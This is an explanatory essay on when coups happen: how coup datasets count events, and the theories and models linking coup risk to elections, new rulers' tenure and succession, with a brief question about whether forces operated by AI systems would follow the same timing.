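# When coups happen: elections, new rulers and succession, and whether AI-operated forces would follow the same timing

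## What a coup is and how its timing is measured

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or officials to overthrow their own country's ruler. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, and almost exactly half succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s but have never stopped.

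Researchers find more coups around elections, early in a ruler's tenure (the time the ruler has been in office so far), and when a ruler is ill or nobody knows who will come next. They disagree about why. Some argue that an election shows plotters how weak a government is. Others focus on the time a new ruler needs to settle in, or on what happens to loyalty once followers expect a ruler to go. Some researchers doubt that timing explains much beyond lasting conditions such as poverty. Studies also differ in what they count, so anyone who wants to test these explanations against each other first has to know what each study counts.

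### What counts as a coup attempt

A coup attempt is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of the state to remove the sitting executive, whether or not it succeeds. This is essentially Powell and Thyne's definition.

A coup attempt must target the chief executive. Nepalese police who rose against their officers over poor rations staged a mutiny, since nobody challenged the prime minister. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed, so that was not a coup attempt either. The attackers must belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. Powell and Thyne include civilians because members of a government often start an attempt on their own, and the army decides later whether it will work. Counting only attempts started by soldiers would therefore include too large a share of successes. Senegal's prime minister,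 Mamadou Dia, made an attempt of this kind in 1962 and failed for lack of military support. A coup can have foreign backing as long as locals carry it out, so the Iranian coup of 1953 counts despite the CIA's part in it. The removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army carried it out.

"Illegal" separates coups from political pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 to step down. "Overt" means that someone visibly tried to take power. This excludes plots and rumours, which the press covers unreliably and governments sometimes invent to justify repression. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who sidelined Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but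 judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing their intentions.

Many studies of timing measure an outcome other than coups. Some use irregular removal, in which a ruler loses office outside the rules, by coup, revolt or similar means. This measure includes removals by popular uprising, which are not coups, and excludes failed coup attempts. Others use regime breakdown, in which a whole ruling group loses power, by a coup or any other route. This measure excludes coups that leave the ruling group in power, such as when one general ousts another as head of the same junta.

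Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, built their dataset, Colpus, to separate coups that only replace the leader from coups that change the regime. They find that poverty predicts only the regime-changing kind. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), whose data appendix works through the Powell and Thyne events case by case, also has coding rules for separating the two. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) defines an "adverse regime change" as a drop of six points or more on the Polity score, which rates how democratic a government is, or a near-total collapse of central authority.

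Rulers also break the law to keep power. A ruler who illegally shuts down parliament, or stays on past the end of a term, carries out a self-coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 seizures of power by sitting rulers from their list because nobody in such cases is trying to unseat the executive. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition, given in the center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th*, that also covers efforts to displace the authority of other branches of government. The center-defined term "auto-coup", as quoted by PolitiFact,
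applies when a sitting ruler illegally assumes extraordinary powers or makes the legislature or the courts powerless. The Cline Center (2022) classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted dissident coup, because different people in the event were doing different things.

A list that includes self-coups will probably show more coups around elections, perhaps many more, because rulers who refuse to leave tend to do so when a vote or a term limit falls due. These additional cases have little to do with discontent among officers.

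The outcomes differ too much to pool the numbers. Powell and Thyne list 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, has only about 145 irregular exits of every kind between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them coups. Irregular exits should outnumber successful coups, because they include them. Either the two sources apply different rules about who was a leader and how that leader left, or the dissertation's figure covers only some of the leaders. In both cases, a doubling of risk in one source is not the same finding as a doubling in the other.

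### How the rules change the counts

Powell and Thyne began with 14 earlier lists, which contained 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006. Merging the overlapping entries left 1,259 alleged coups. At least two lists agreed on the exact date and outcome of 377 of these. Powell and Thyne could confirm 73 of the other 882. They found seven more cases, which were not on any of the lists, by searching the press up to 2010, bringing the total to 457.

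So they excluded far more alleged coups than they kept. For 171, they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had made an open move to take power, and 153 were really rebel fighting. They could not identify another 139, mostly because a source gave only the year for a country that had several attempts that year. One earlier list, for example, has a single successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961, with no day or month, while other lists have coups there on three separate dates. A study of timing cannot use an event without a specific date, even if the coup was real.

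The Cline Center counts more events. Version 2.2.2 of its data, released in February 2026, lists 1,161 from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. An earlier version, which ran to the end of 2023, had 1,000. New events in the world account for little of the increase. According to the Cline Center's release notes, only 48 of the 161 additional events came from its regular annual reviews. Another 66 came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 came from a review of Colpus. The number of conspiracies grew by 76 and the number of realized coups by only 29. This is roughly what one would expect, because a change of ruler is hard to miss, while distinguishing a conspiracy from loose talk depends on a coder's judgment.

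Some of these judgments concern events close to elections. The Cline Center at first listed an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022, two months after a presidential election, but later reclassified it as a conspiracy. A study of only realized and attempted coups would include or omit this post-election case depending on when the data were downloaded.

The Center for Systemic Peace counts successful, attempted, plotted and alleged coups separately, so users can choose how certain a case must be to include it. It leaves out transfers of office that follow a ruler's death or incapacity. That rule makes sense for research on succession, where the death is a possible cause of a coup.

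Recent cases are no easier to classify. Powell and Thyne provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and at the same time announced substantial revisions to their whole list. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) called the same events a mutiny. The right word depends on whether the young soldiers meant to remove the head of the junta, which outsiders may not know for some time.

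Powell and Thyne's heavy reliance on the Western press may also distort the recorded timing of coups. The *New York Times* accounts for 77% of the sources they list. They checked whether unverifiable events clustered in particular regions or decades and found no statistically significant pattern, but they did not check for clustering within the year. Elections bring in foreign reporters, so a small failed attempt near polling day may be more likely to be recorded than the same attempt in a quiet month.

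### Hazards, windows and yearly data

The hazard of a coup attempt is the chance that one happens in a given period, provided one has not already happened. A window is a limited period in which a country's hazard is higher than usual for that country, so a window in a stable country may still be safer than an ordinary month in an unstable one.

Studies report hazards by the year, the month or even the day, and readers need to be able to move between them. Take a country with a 3% risk of a coup attempt in a year. (The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study.) If the risk is the same in every month, the monthly hazard *h* has to satisfy

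(1 − *h*)¹² = 1 − 0.03

because getting through the year means getting through twelve months in a row. This gives *h* of about 0.25%. Now suppose that an election multiplies the hazard by five. The monthly figure rises to about 1.25%, or one chance in eighty. A fivefold increase sounds alarming, and it is a large effect, yet 79 such months out of 80 would still pass without an attempt.

The same arithmetic shows how yearly data can obscure a short period of high risk. If the fivefold hazard lasts one month and the other eleven stay normal, the yearly risk rises from 3% to just under 4%. If it lasts three months, the yearly risk is nearly 6%. A researcher with one observation per country per year would see a modest difference between election years and other years, but could not tell whether the risk rose sharply for a short time or slightly for the whole year.

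An analysis by year can also lose the order of events. In the codebook to their data, Powell and Thyne (2011) describe one file that lists each coup attempt with its day, month and year, and another that has one row for each country and year, with room for the dates of up to four attempts. The yearly file is convenient because other data, such as economic growth figures, are usually yearly too. The order is lost when a researcher ignores the dates and records only whether the country had an election that year and whether it had a coup attempt. If a country holds an election in June, an attempt in March then produces the same row as an attempt in October, although the officers in March may have wanted to prevent the vote and those in October may have been reacting to the result. A researcher can't tell from the row which of these explanations of why elections are dangerous is correct.

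If the March coup succeeds and the new rulers cancel the election, the row records a coup in a year without an election, and the case counts as evidence against a link between elections and coups. An election in December and a coup the following January appear in separate rows. Researchers sometimes use the previous year's election as the predictor, which gets the order right but ignores everything that happens in the election year itself. Tenure has a similar problem. Two rulers hold office in the year of a successful coup, and if the researcher assigns the year to whoever is in power on 31 December, the coup appears to have overthrown the person who led it.

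Exact dates solve most of this problem, but they don't rule out reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. For example, a political crisis that would have led to a coup anyway might force an early election.

### Disposition and opportunity

The British political scientist Samuel Finer provided two terms for describing what a window might do. *The Man on Horseback* (Finer, 1962) separates the armed forces' disposition to intervene in politics from their opportunity to do so. Disposition is whether those with arms want a coup, and opportunity is whether circumstances make one feasible.

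For Finer, disposition consists of motives and a mood. The motives include the officers' idea of the national interest, the interests of the army as an institution, and personal ambition. These motives are necessary, but officers do not act on them until an emotion prompts them to, very often humiliation in Finer's cases. Egyptian officers came home from defeat in Palestine in 1948 convinced that the court and the general staff had betrayed them with defective weapons, and four years later a group of them overthrew the king. Opportunity comes from conditions outside the army. It grows when the government comes to depend on the army, in a war or in a domestic crisis that it can survive only by force, and when the public thinks well of soldiers and badly of politicians.

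According to Finer, the army intervenes when it has both the disposition and the opportunity, and does nothing when it has neither. An army with the opportunity but not the disposition usually holds back. In Iraq in 1952, for example, the chief of the general staff became prime minister to restore order after riots, restored it, and resigned two months later. Disposition without opportunity produces failures such as the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920. General Sanjurjo, who rose against the Spanish Republic in 1932, knew he would lose but felt honour-bound to try.

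Those failures are a good reason to count attempts as well as successes. Several older lists include only successful coups, which makes it impossible to tell from them whether officers are more likely to attempt a coup in a given period or only more likely to succeed.

The claim that a window exists means that an election, a new ruler or an open succession gives people who may have wanted a coup for years a temporary opportunity to carry one out. This extends Finer's scheme. He did not discuss these windows as such, and the opportunities he described are wars, crises and power vacuums, which don't happen on a schedule. He did think, however, that how and when an army intervenes usually depends on opportunity, even when it already wants to intervene. The distinction between opportunity and motive also matters for AI-operated forces, meaning armed forces in which AI systems, not soldiers, carry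 out most orders. A disputed succession might leave such forces as open to capture as any army, whether or not they had anything like an officer's wounded pride.

Opportunity and disposition are hard to separate in practice. Finer observed that simply realizing nobody can stop them may put soldiers in the mood to act, in which case the opportunity has created the disposition. Civilian misrule, he wrote, gives the military opportunity, motive and pretext together. In his account of Pakistan in 1958, an election was due the following February, and everyone assumed that the government of the day would rig it. In the East Bengal parliament, the opposition had the Speaker certified as mad, and government supporters then beat the Deputy Speaker to death with pieces of wood. The army took power that October. The coming election had helped to discredit the politicians, which made a coup easier, and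 had disgusted the generals enough to want one.

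## The view that elections show plotters when a government is weak

The Pakistani generals of 1958 acted before anyone had voted, but other plotters have waited for the result. Wig and Rød (2016) point out in *Cues to Coup Plotters* that a large proportion of coup attempts in autocracies come soon after elections. It isn't obvious why military officers would care how civilians vote. Wig and Rød argue that a weak result for the government shows people inside it how strong the opposition is. Several other political scientists hold some version of this view.

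### Why officers care about votes

*Forcing Consent* (Rozenas 2013), a mathematical model of rigged elections, gives two reasons why popularity helps protect a ruler from coups. A handful of officers can carry out a coup, but strong civilian opposition can make it fail or turn it into a war. Such opposition defeated both the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920 and the revolt of French generals in 1961. Plotters also have less reason to replace a popular ruler, because the successor will be less popular and so easier to challenge in turn. Some rulers who distrust their army seek public support for this reason, and Rozenas gives the example of General Ziaur Rahman of Bangladesh.

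In a dictatorship, however, nobody has a good estimate of how popular the ruler is. People lie to pollsters, and even the secret police may misjudge this because bad news is risky to report. Rozenas therefore assumes that the ruler and the challengers are equally unsure.

An election gives all plotters new evidence of the government's strength at the same time, through vote shares, boycotts and protests. Hafner-Burton, Hyde and Jablonski (2016), in *Surviving Elections*, describe most boycotts as costly signals, in which a party gives up its chance of seats to discredit the vote. Some parties boycott only to save face when they expect to lose, so plotters can't treat every boycott as a sign of the party's strength. Protests are rare before polling day, when opponents can still hope to win and don't know how many others would join them. After the result, they know more about the government's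 popularity and have fewer alternatives to protest.

A coup also requires several people to move together. Imagine a colonel who privately thinks the president is finished. He doesn't know whether the commander of the next brigade agrees, and asking could get him shot. He will join a coup only if he expects most of the others to join. A secret report that the president's support has collapsed would confirm his opinion, but he still wouldn't know who else had read it. If the radio announces that the president has lost the vote in the capital, the colonel knows that the other officers have heard the news, and that they know he has too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it can change what the officers do even if the result surprises none of them. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, in *Autocratic Elections*, likewise treat elections as focal points, which let people coordinate without arranging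 it beforehand.

This step is weaker than it looks, because an election shows whether civilians support the government, while a colonel planning a coup mostly needs to know what other military units will do. He may well conclude that the presidential guard is still loyal to a president who has lost the voters' support.

A big victory, by contrast, should deter plotters. In the master's thesis *Institutions Under Authoritarianism and Coup Attempts*, written before the article with Wig, Rød (2012) argues that rulers who win by large margins look almost invincible to their own elites. Rød found fewer coup attempts between 1950 and 2008 in autocracies that had legislatures, parties or elections than in those without them. This only weakly supports the informational view, because legislatures and parties also give potential rivals jobs and money, and Rød found no difference in risk between autocracies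 with different sets of these institutions.

### Striking before a revolution does

Wig and Rød argue that insiders of an autocracy remove the ruler to protect their own privileges, which depend on the regime's survival. They take a poor election result, or an angry reaction to it, as a sign that a full revolution might succeed, in which case they would lose everything along with the ruler. The coup can be a concession, if the insiders hope that the opposition will back down once the person it most hates has gone. It can also be a way to repress harder, by replacing a ruler who hesitates to use force with someone who will use it.

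*The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, Higashijima's study of how autocrats design elections, gives Algeria as a case of an election that went wrong for its organisers. In December 1991 President Chadli Bendjedid held the country's first multiparty national election. The Islamic Salvation Front unexpectedly swept the first round, and the army took power before the second, in what looks like the repressive kind of coup.

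Algeria also shows that fear of revolution is different from the belief that nobody will defend an unpopular ruler. The generals had just learned that a large part of the public backed a movement they meant to suppress. That made both a coup and waiting more dangerous. In Finer's terms, the election result increased the generals' disposition to act without giving them a better opportunity.

Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. Suppose that insiders want only to keep their positions. If they do nothing, they keep them unless a revolution succeeds, which has probability *q*. If they attempt a coup, they keep their positions with probability *p*, the chance that the coup works. They should strike when

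*p* > 1 − *q*

Before the election, a coup has a 50% chance of working (*p*) and the risk of revolution (*q*) is 10%. The insiders do nothing, because that gives them a 90% chance of avoiding revolution. The government then does badly at the polls, and the risk of revolution rises to 60%. The chance that a coup works falls to 45%, because the opposition is now confident and organised. Doing nothing now gives the insiders only a 40% chance, so they attempt a coup even though it has become harder.

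The success rate of coup attempts could help tell the two motives apart. If officers strike because the public has abandoned the ruler, a larger share of attempts should succeed after weak election results. If they strike because they fear a revolution, attempts should become more frequent but not necessarily more successful. A study that records only whether an attempt followed a weak result can't distinguish between the motives.

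Wig and Rød's statistical comparison of many autocracies supports the link between weak election results and coup attempts. They present this finding as a qualification to the common claim that elections stabilise autocracies. Powell and Besaw, in *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État*, report a similar pattern using CoupCast, which forecasts each country's coup risk every month. When an incumbent loses, the estimated risk rises significantly over the next six months, in democracies as well as autocracies.

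Powell and Besaw also forecast Zimbabwe's coup risk after its election of July 2018, the first since the army removed Robert Mugabe. If Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had taken over after the coup, won, the estimated risk would fall over nine months almost to its level before the coup. If the opposition candidate, Nelson Chamisa, won, it would stay at around the 90th percentile of all countries. These forecasts are based on patterns in earlier elections, so they summarize past cases and don't provide a new test. Besides revealing weakness, a defeat also puts someone new in charge, whom the army may dislike for other reasons.

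The informational view doesn't easily explain why the same forecasts also show a higher risk in the months before an election, when plotters have no vote share to react to. Zimbabwe had the highest estimated risk in the world in July 2018, just before its election. In Mali, soldiers took power in March 2012, a month before a scheduled election. Boycotts and campaign crowds give plotters some information early, but the view explains coups after the count much better than those that prevent an election.

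Most autocrats stay in power even after the votes are counted. Higashijima finds that 7.1% of autocratic elections between 1960 and 2010 led to a change of leader. This figure includes opposition victories as well as coups, so successful coups must have followed a smaller share of elections. It excludes failed coup attempts.

Protests followed 19.6% of the same elections. In a study of 458 elections between 1981 and 2004, Hafner-Burton and colleagues find that incumbents who faced protests after an election were more than three times as likely to resign under pressure or hold new elections. Only a few of the cases in which incumbents lost ground after protests were coups, so this result is mainly about concessions to civilians.

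Other evidence suggests that officers don't respond to all unrest in the same way. *Grist to the mill of subversion*, which covers governments fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005, reports that strikes made coup attempts more likely but demonstrations and riots did not. It argues that soldiers took strikes as a sign that a subversive enemy was getting stronger, and that business owners supported a coup in the hope of ending costly walkouts. If plotters were only looking for evidence of public discontent, riots should have made coup attempts more likely too. The finding comes from wars, though, and may not hold for elections in peacetime.

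### A test using electoral rules

A government that does badly in an election usually has other problems. A recession, for example, can reduce its vote share and also anger the army. If so, coups will be more common when vote shares are low, even if no officer looks at the results.

Rozenas and Zeigler (2019), in *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks*, partly avoid this problem. Under plurality rules, only the candidate with the most votes wins, so supporters of a small party have a reason to vote strategically, for whichever large party they dislike less. Other systems, such as proportional representation, give smaller parties a better chance of seats, so people can vote for the party they prefer. Rozenas and Zeigler argue that plotters learn less from an election in which many people vote strategically.

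An invented example shows why. In one country, 40% of voters support the government, 30% support the main opposition party and 30% support a third party. Under proportional representation, the government gets 40% of the vote. Under plurality rules, the third party's supporters expect it to lose, so they split their votes evenly between the two larger parties, and the government gets 55%. In a second country with no third party, 55% of voters support the government, so it gets 55% under either system. An officer looking at plurality results would see 55% in both countries, although only the second government has majority support.

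Rozenas and Zeigler find that incumbents who did well in an election face a lower risk of coup attempts, except in plurality systems, where the winner's vote share does not predict them. This is a strong test of the informational view because most rival explanations do not involve electoral rules. If recessions caused both the lost votes and the coups, low vote shares should go with coups under either kind of rule. The informational view, unlike most others, implies that the link should be weaker where results are harder to interpret.

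The test does not rule out a rival explanation, which is that officers might be reacting to a government that cannot govern, without drawing any conclusion about public opinion. Under proportional representation, a party that wins with 30% of the vote usually has to govern in a coalition, which may quarrel or collapse. Plurality rules can turn 40% of the vote into a secure majority of seats. Comparing governments that hold the same share of seats but won different shares of the vote would help separate the two explanations. Countries also don't choose their electoral rules at random, so plurality systems may differ in other ways that affect coups.

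Rozenas and Zeigler apply their argument to a famous failure, the Spanish coup of 1936, and a famous success, the Chilean coup of 1973.

Spain's electoral law gave most of the seats in each district to the leading list, which pushed the parties into broad alliances. In February 1936 the Popular Front, an alliance that ranged from moderate republicans to communists, won narrowly in votes but by a large margin in seats. Many anarchists, who usually refused to vote on principle, supported it because it promised to release political prisoners. Officers could not easily tell from this result how many Spaniards would fight for the government. The generals rose in July but failed to take Madrid or Barcelona, and nearly three years of civil war followed. This fits the idea that uninformative elections leave plotters unsure how strong a government is. But a clearer result might not have stopped them.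 General Sanjurjo, who was meant to lead the rising, had already attempted a coup in August 1932, a year after republicans and socialists clearly won the June 1931 election.

In Chile's congressional election of March 1973, held under proportional representation, the parties supporting President Salvador Allende won about 44% of the vote and the opposition about 55%. Officers could see from the result that most voters opposed the government, and in September the armed forces took power within a day.

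The Chilean case fits this view less neatly. Allende had won the presidency in 1970 with only about 36% of the vote in a three-way race, so 44% was a respectable result, and better than many of his opponents had expected. They had hoped to win the two-thirds of the Senate they needed to remove him legally, and they fell short. The election may have made a coup more likely mainly by closing that legal route, rather than by showing that the government was weak.

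### What a rigged result can reveal

Over 80% of authoritarian regimes hold elections, according to *Authoritarian elections a game free analysis* (2024), and many of them rig the outcome. An obvious objection to this view is that nobody can learn anything from rigged results, so a general would have no reason to pay attention when a government jails its opponents and then announces that it has won 84% of the vote.

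Rozenas's answer is that observers can correct for the rigging if they have a rough idea of how much there was. In his model, everyone who supports the ruler votes for the ruler. Opponents do so only if intimidation, bribery or similar pressure works on them. Let θ be the share of the population that really supports the ruler, and *r* the share of opponents who give in. The ruler's share of the vote is then

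*y* = θ + *r*(1 − θ)

If 20% of people support the ruler and 60% of the rest give in, the result is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 68%. An observer who knew *r* exactly could work back from 68% to the true 20%.

In practice observers are also unsure about *r*, so Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, is useful. Suppose a general thinks the ruler is equally likely to be strong, with 60% real support, or weak, with 20%. The general also thinks that, under either kind of ruler, there is a three in four chance that the pressure on voters was moderate and a one in four chance that it was heavy. The formula above gives four possible results.

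| | Moderate pressure (*r* = 0.6) | Heavy pressure (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ruler (θ = 0.6) | 84% | 92% |
| Weak ruler (θ = 0.2) | 68% | 84% |

Now the government announces 84%. A strong ruler gets this result if the pressure was moderate, which has a probability of 0.75. A weak ruler gets it only if the pressure was heavy, which has a probability of 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ruler is weak is

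(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.25

The general knew the election was rigged, but still has good reason to halve the estimated chance that the ruler is weak, from 50% to 25%. If the government had announced 68%, which would be a landslide in an honest election, the general would have known for certain that the ruler was weak, because a strong ruler would have won a larger share with the same pressure.

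The change in belief can change what the general does. In Rozenas's model, power has a value of 1 and each side loses an amount *c* if they fight, so a challenger who wins with probability π can expect to gain π − *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and a challenge succeeds only against a weak ruler. Before the election π is 0.5, so a challenge is worthwhile. After a result of 84%, π is 0.25 and it isn't. Some weak rulers survive this way because observers can't distinguish them from strong ones. After a result of 68%, π is 1, and in the model the ruler does better to give up power than to fight.

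The example also helps to explain why autocrats announce such implausible margins. A modest victory would let observers work out how little real support the ruler had. According to Rozenas, the result has to exceed the highest level of support anyone thinks the ruler could really have. But if every opponent gives in, every ruler gets 100%, strong or weak, and the general learns nothing. A ruler under threat therefore has to allow enough real voting for the result to be believable. Higashijima argues that some rulers overestimate their popularity, rig too little and fail to win big, which encourages coups.

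This argument assumes that observers can see roughly how much the government pressured voters. If the government instead changes the count after the vote, the ruler knows the real result and the public doesn't. Rozenas extends the model to cover such fraud, which observers sometimes detect from clues such as results released suspiciously late, as in Zimbabwe in 2008, or suspiciously early, as in Iran in 2009. An interior minister or an officer who guarded the ballots may also know that the ruler lost, but can't be sure which colleagues know it too, which makes it harder for them to coordinate a coup.

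Rozenas tests the main implication of the model with data on political arrests in the Soviet Union, where voters had no choice of party. He finds that even these elections reduced how much people expressed anti-government feeling. This is evidence that a rigged election can change behaviour, though the study concerns ordinary critics, not officers who command troops.

People close to the ruler may have much less need of an election to judge the government's strength. General Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay claimed nearly nine tenths of the vote in February 1988. A year later General Andrés Rodríguez, one of his oldest allies, overthrew him. Rød examines this overthrow and two others because they were unexpected. Stroessner had a legislature, a ruling party and a long record of winning elections. Rodríguez had spent decades inside that government and had other ways to judge its strength.

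## The view that new rulers are exposed until their power is settled

General Stroessner had ruled Paraguay for more than 34 years when Rodríguez overthrew him. Few rulers last nearly as long. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018), which extends a standard dataset of political leaders, finds that half of rulers who depend on a small group of supporters leave office within two and a half years.

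Several political scientists think a coup is most likely early in a ruler's tenure, before the ruler has had time to put trusted people in charge of troops, police and money. On this view, an election is dangerous when it brings in someone new, whatever the result shows about public opinion. A ruler who inherits or seizes power without an election should face the same danger.

### Svolik's model of a ruler and the ruler's allies

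The best-known version is the mathematical model in Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). It has two players, a dictator and a ruling coalition of the allies who keep the dictator in office, such as generals and ministers. They agree to share power, but no independent court can hold either side to the agreement. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) treats this lack of independent enforcement as the essential difference between a dictatorship and a democracy.

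The dictator can keep to the agreement or quietly take more power than it allows, for example by giving a cousin command of the secret police. The allies see only imperfect signs of this, so they may not be able to tell whether a new appointment is a power grab or an ordinary promotion. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that a ruler knows more than the allies about the government's affairs and so can understate how much there is to share.

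The allies then decide whether to attempt a coup. They have no milder punishment, and they may die if the coup fails, so they hold back unless they are fairly sure the ruler is cheating. If they do nothing, the ruler keeps the extra power, and a later coup is less likely to succeed.

A simplified version of the allies' choice, with figures that are not Svolik's, shows where this leads. Let *s* be the probability, in the allies' judgment, that the ruler is taking their power, and let π be the chance that a coup would succeed. Losing their share of power would cost the allies 4 units, and a failed coup would cost them 10. A successful coup leaves them as well off as before. They should act when

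4*s* > 10(1 − π)

At first a coup has an 80% chance of success. The right-hand side is then 2, so the allies should act if they think it more likely than not that the ruler is cheating. The signs are ambiguous, and the allies do nothing. The ruler was cheating, and the chance of a successful coup falls to 65%. Now the allies need to be at least 88% sure. They hesitate again, and the chance falls to 50%. The right-hand side is now 5, which is more than the allies could lose by doing nothing, so they will not act even if they have proof.

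Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and "established" once they can't. Coups happen in contested dictatorships partly because the allies have poor information. If they could see every power grab, a ruler who expected them to respond would usually not risk one. Because they can't see every one, they sometimes miss a real power grab and sometimes try to overthrow a ruler who has kept the agreement to share power.

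The model therefore predicts that the risk of a coup is high early in a ruler's tenure and falls if the ruler survives. It also helps explain why some dictators last a few months and others last decades. Two rulers can start with the same allies and army, but one may rule for life if their first few power grabs go unpunished.

*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012), a chapter on how shared rule turns into personal dictatorship, opens with Stalin. He began as one of the less prominent Bolshevik leaders, gradually defeated his rivals, and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal control.

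However, many rulers don't hide what they are doing. Jun Koga (2013), who later published as Jun Koga Sudduth, makes this objection in a dissertation on how dictators remove rivals, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. Koga points out that Saddam Hussein usually named officers he suspected of disloyalty in front of their colleagues, because he wanted the others to see what happened to the suspects. Secrecy may explain how a ruler moves money or builds a network of informers, but not how a ruler can dismiss half the general staff and survive.

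Power can also settle without any one person taking all of it. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which members of a ruling group can eliminate one another. Any subgroup can remove the rest if it has more power in total, but no one can make a binding promise to stop there. If three people have power of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and the group of three is stable.

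If a fourth person with power of 10 joins, the other three can remove the newcomer, even though the newcomer is the most powerful member, because they have 12 between them. They have no reason to hesitate, since they are stable without the newcomer. If a fifth person with power of 20 also joins, all five are safe. The other four could remove the fifth, but the person with 10 won't help, because that person would be removed next.

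Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the situation in their model resembles that of the Soviet leadership in 1953. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, was safe while Stalin was alive. Stalin died in March, and the other leaders arrested Beria in June. In this model, the members of a new leadership are in danger until they form a coalition that nobody can gain by breaking up, which could take a few weeks or several years. In Svolik's model, safety depends much more closely on how long one ruler has been in office.

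### Whether the risk of losing office falls with time

The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle provided much of the early evidence for this view. In 1992 they examined 2,256 leaders in 167 countries and found that the longer a leader had been in office, the lower the risk of losing it by any means.

Later data from Africa show the same pattern. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, estimate that an African leader had about a 17% chance of losing office in the first year, and about half that chance in the tenth year if still in power. Bienen and van de Walle had earlier found very similar figures for Africa.

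Francois and colleagues mainly study ministers, whose careers follow a different course from those of rulers. They recorded the members of every government in 15 African countries between 1960 and 2004. Between a minister's first and fifth years under the same leader, the risk of dismissal typically rose by about half. In some countries it fell again for ministers who lasted longer.

Their explanation is that a minister needs time to build the connections that a coup requires. The leader sees this and dismisses ministers before they become too dangerous. But a minister who survives long enough may stop being a threat, because a successful plotter would give up a fairly safe post to become a new ruler, which is much less secure. If that is right, established rulers are safer partly because anyone who replaced them would be vulnerable at first.

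Francois and colleagues take the early danger to new leaders as given in their model, and attribute it to causes such as foreign intervention, changes in international alliances and a leader's lack of an established base. Only the last of these resembles Svolik's argument.

A more basic problem with using these figures as evidence about coups is that they count exits "by any means," including election defeats, resignations under party pressure, and handovers at the end of a fixed term. A caretaker president who steps down after six months, as planned, makes the first year of office look dangerous even though the military played no part.

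### Coups compared with other ways of losing office

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith separate regular removals, which follow a country's existing rules and include retirements, from irregular ones. They exclude irregular removals in which a foreign power helped. Of the 1,473 leaders they analyze, 1,005 left by regular means and 186 by irregular means.

They sort countries by the size of the winning coalition, *W*, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. The scale has five steps from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). They expected rulers with small coalitions to be at high risk at first, because a new ruler's supporters can't yet be confident of keeping their places, and to become safer over time.

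To measure the trend they use a Weibull model, a standard formula for how a hazard changes over time:

*H*(*t*) = *p*λ*t*^(*p* − 1)

Here *t* is the time in office, and λ combines the other influences on the risk, such as national income and the ruler's age. The hazard falls over time if the shape parameter *p* is below 1, stays flat if *p* equals 1, and rises if *p* is above 1. The hazard after ten years is 10^(*p* − 1) times the hazard after one year, whatever the value of λ.

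For regular removals in the smallest coalitions, *p* is about 0.37, so the risk after ten years is less than a quarter of the risk after one year. For irregular removals in the same countries, *p* is about 0.91, so the risk falls by only about 18% over the same period, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of about 14%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the irregular risk as relatively constant.

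This counts against the view that time protects a ruler from coups. Force matters most in these countries, since 46% of rulers with the smallest coalitions left office irregularly, compared with under 1% of those with the largest. Most of the well-known decline in the risk of removal is a decline in regular removals.

The same estimates hold the ruler's age constant, but rulers grow older in office. Ten extra years of age raise the risk of irregular removal by about 60%, which more than cancels the small benefit of ten years in office. A dictator with a very small coalition who takes power at 50 would therefore be in slightly more danger of irregular removal at 60 than at 50.

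The estimates fit Svolik's view better in the middle of the scale. Where *W* is 0.5, they imply a *p* of about 0.67 for irregular removals, and the risk roughly halves between the first year and the tenth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had expected the risk to fall most sharply in the smallest coalitions, so the pattern for irregular removals is the opposite of what they predicted.

Irregular removals include more than coups, though. By Svolik's count, which Koga reproduces, 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 of them in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, transitions to democracy 30, assassinations 20 and foreign interventions 16. Because about a third of cases had causes other than coups, the risk of a coup could fall while the overall risk of irregular removal stayed flat. For example, if the yearly risk of a coup dropped from 4% to 3% and the risk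 of an uprising rose from 1% to 2%, the total would stay at 5%.

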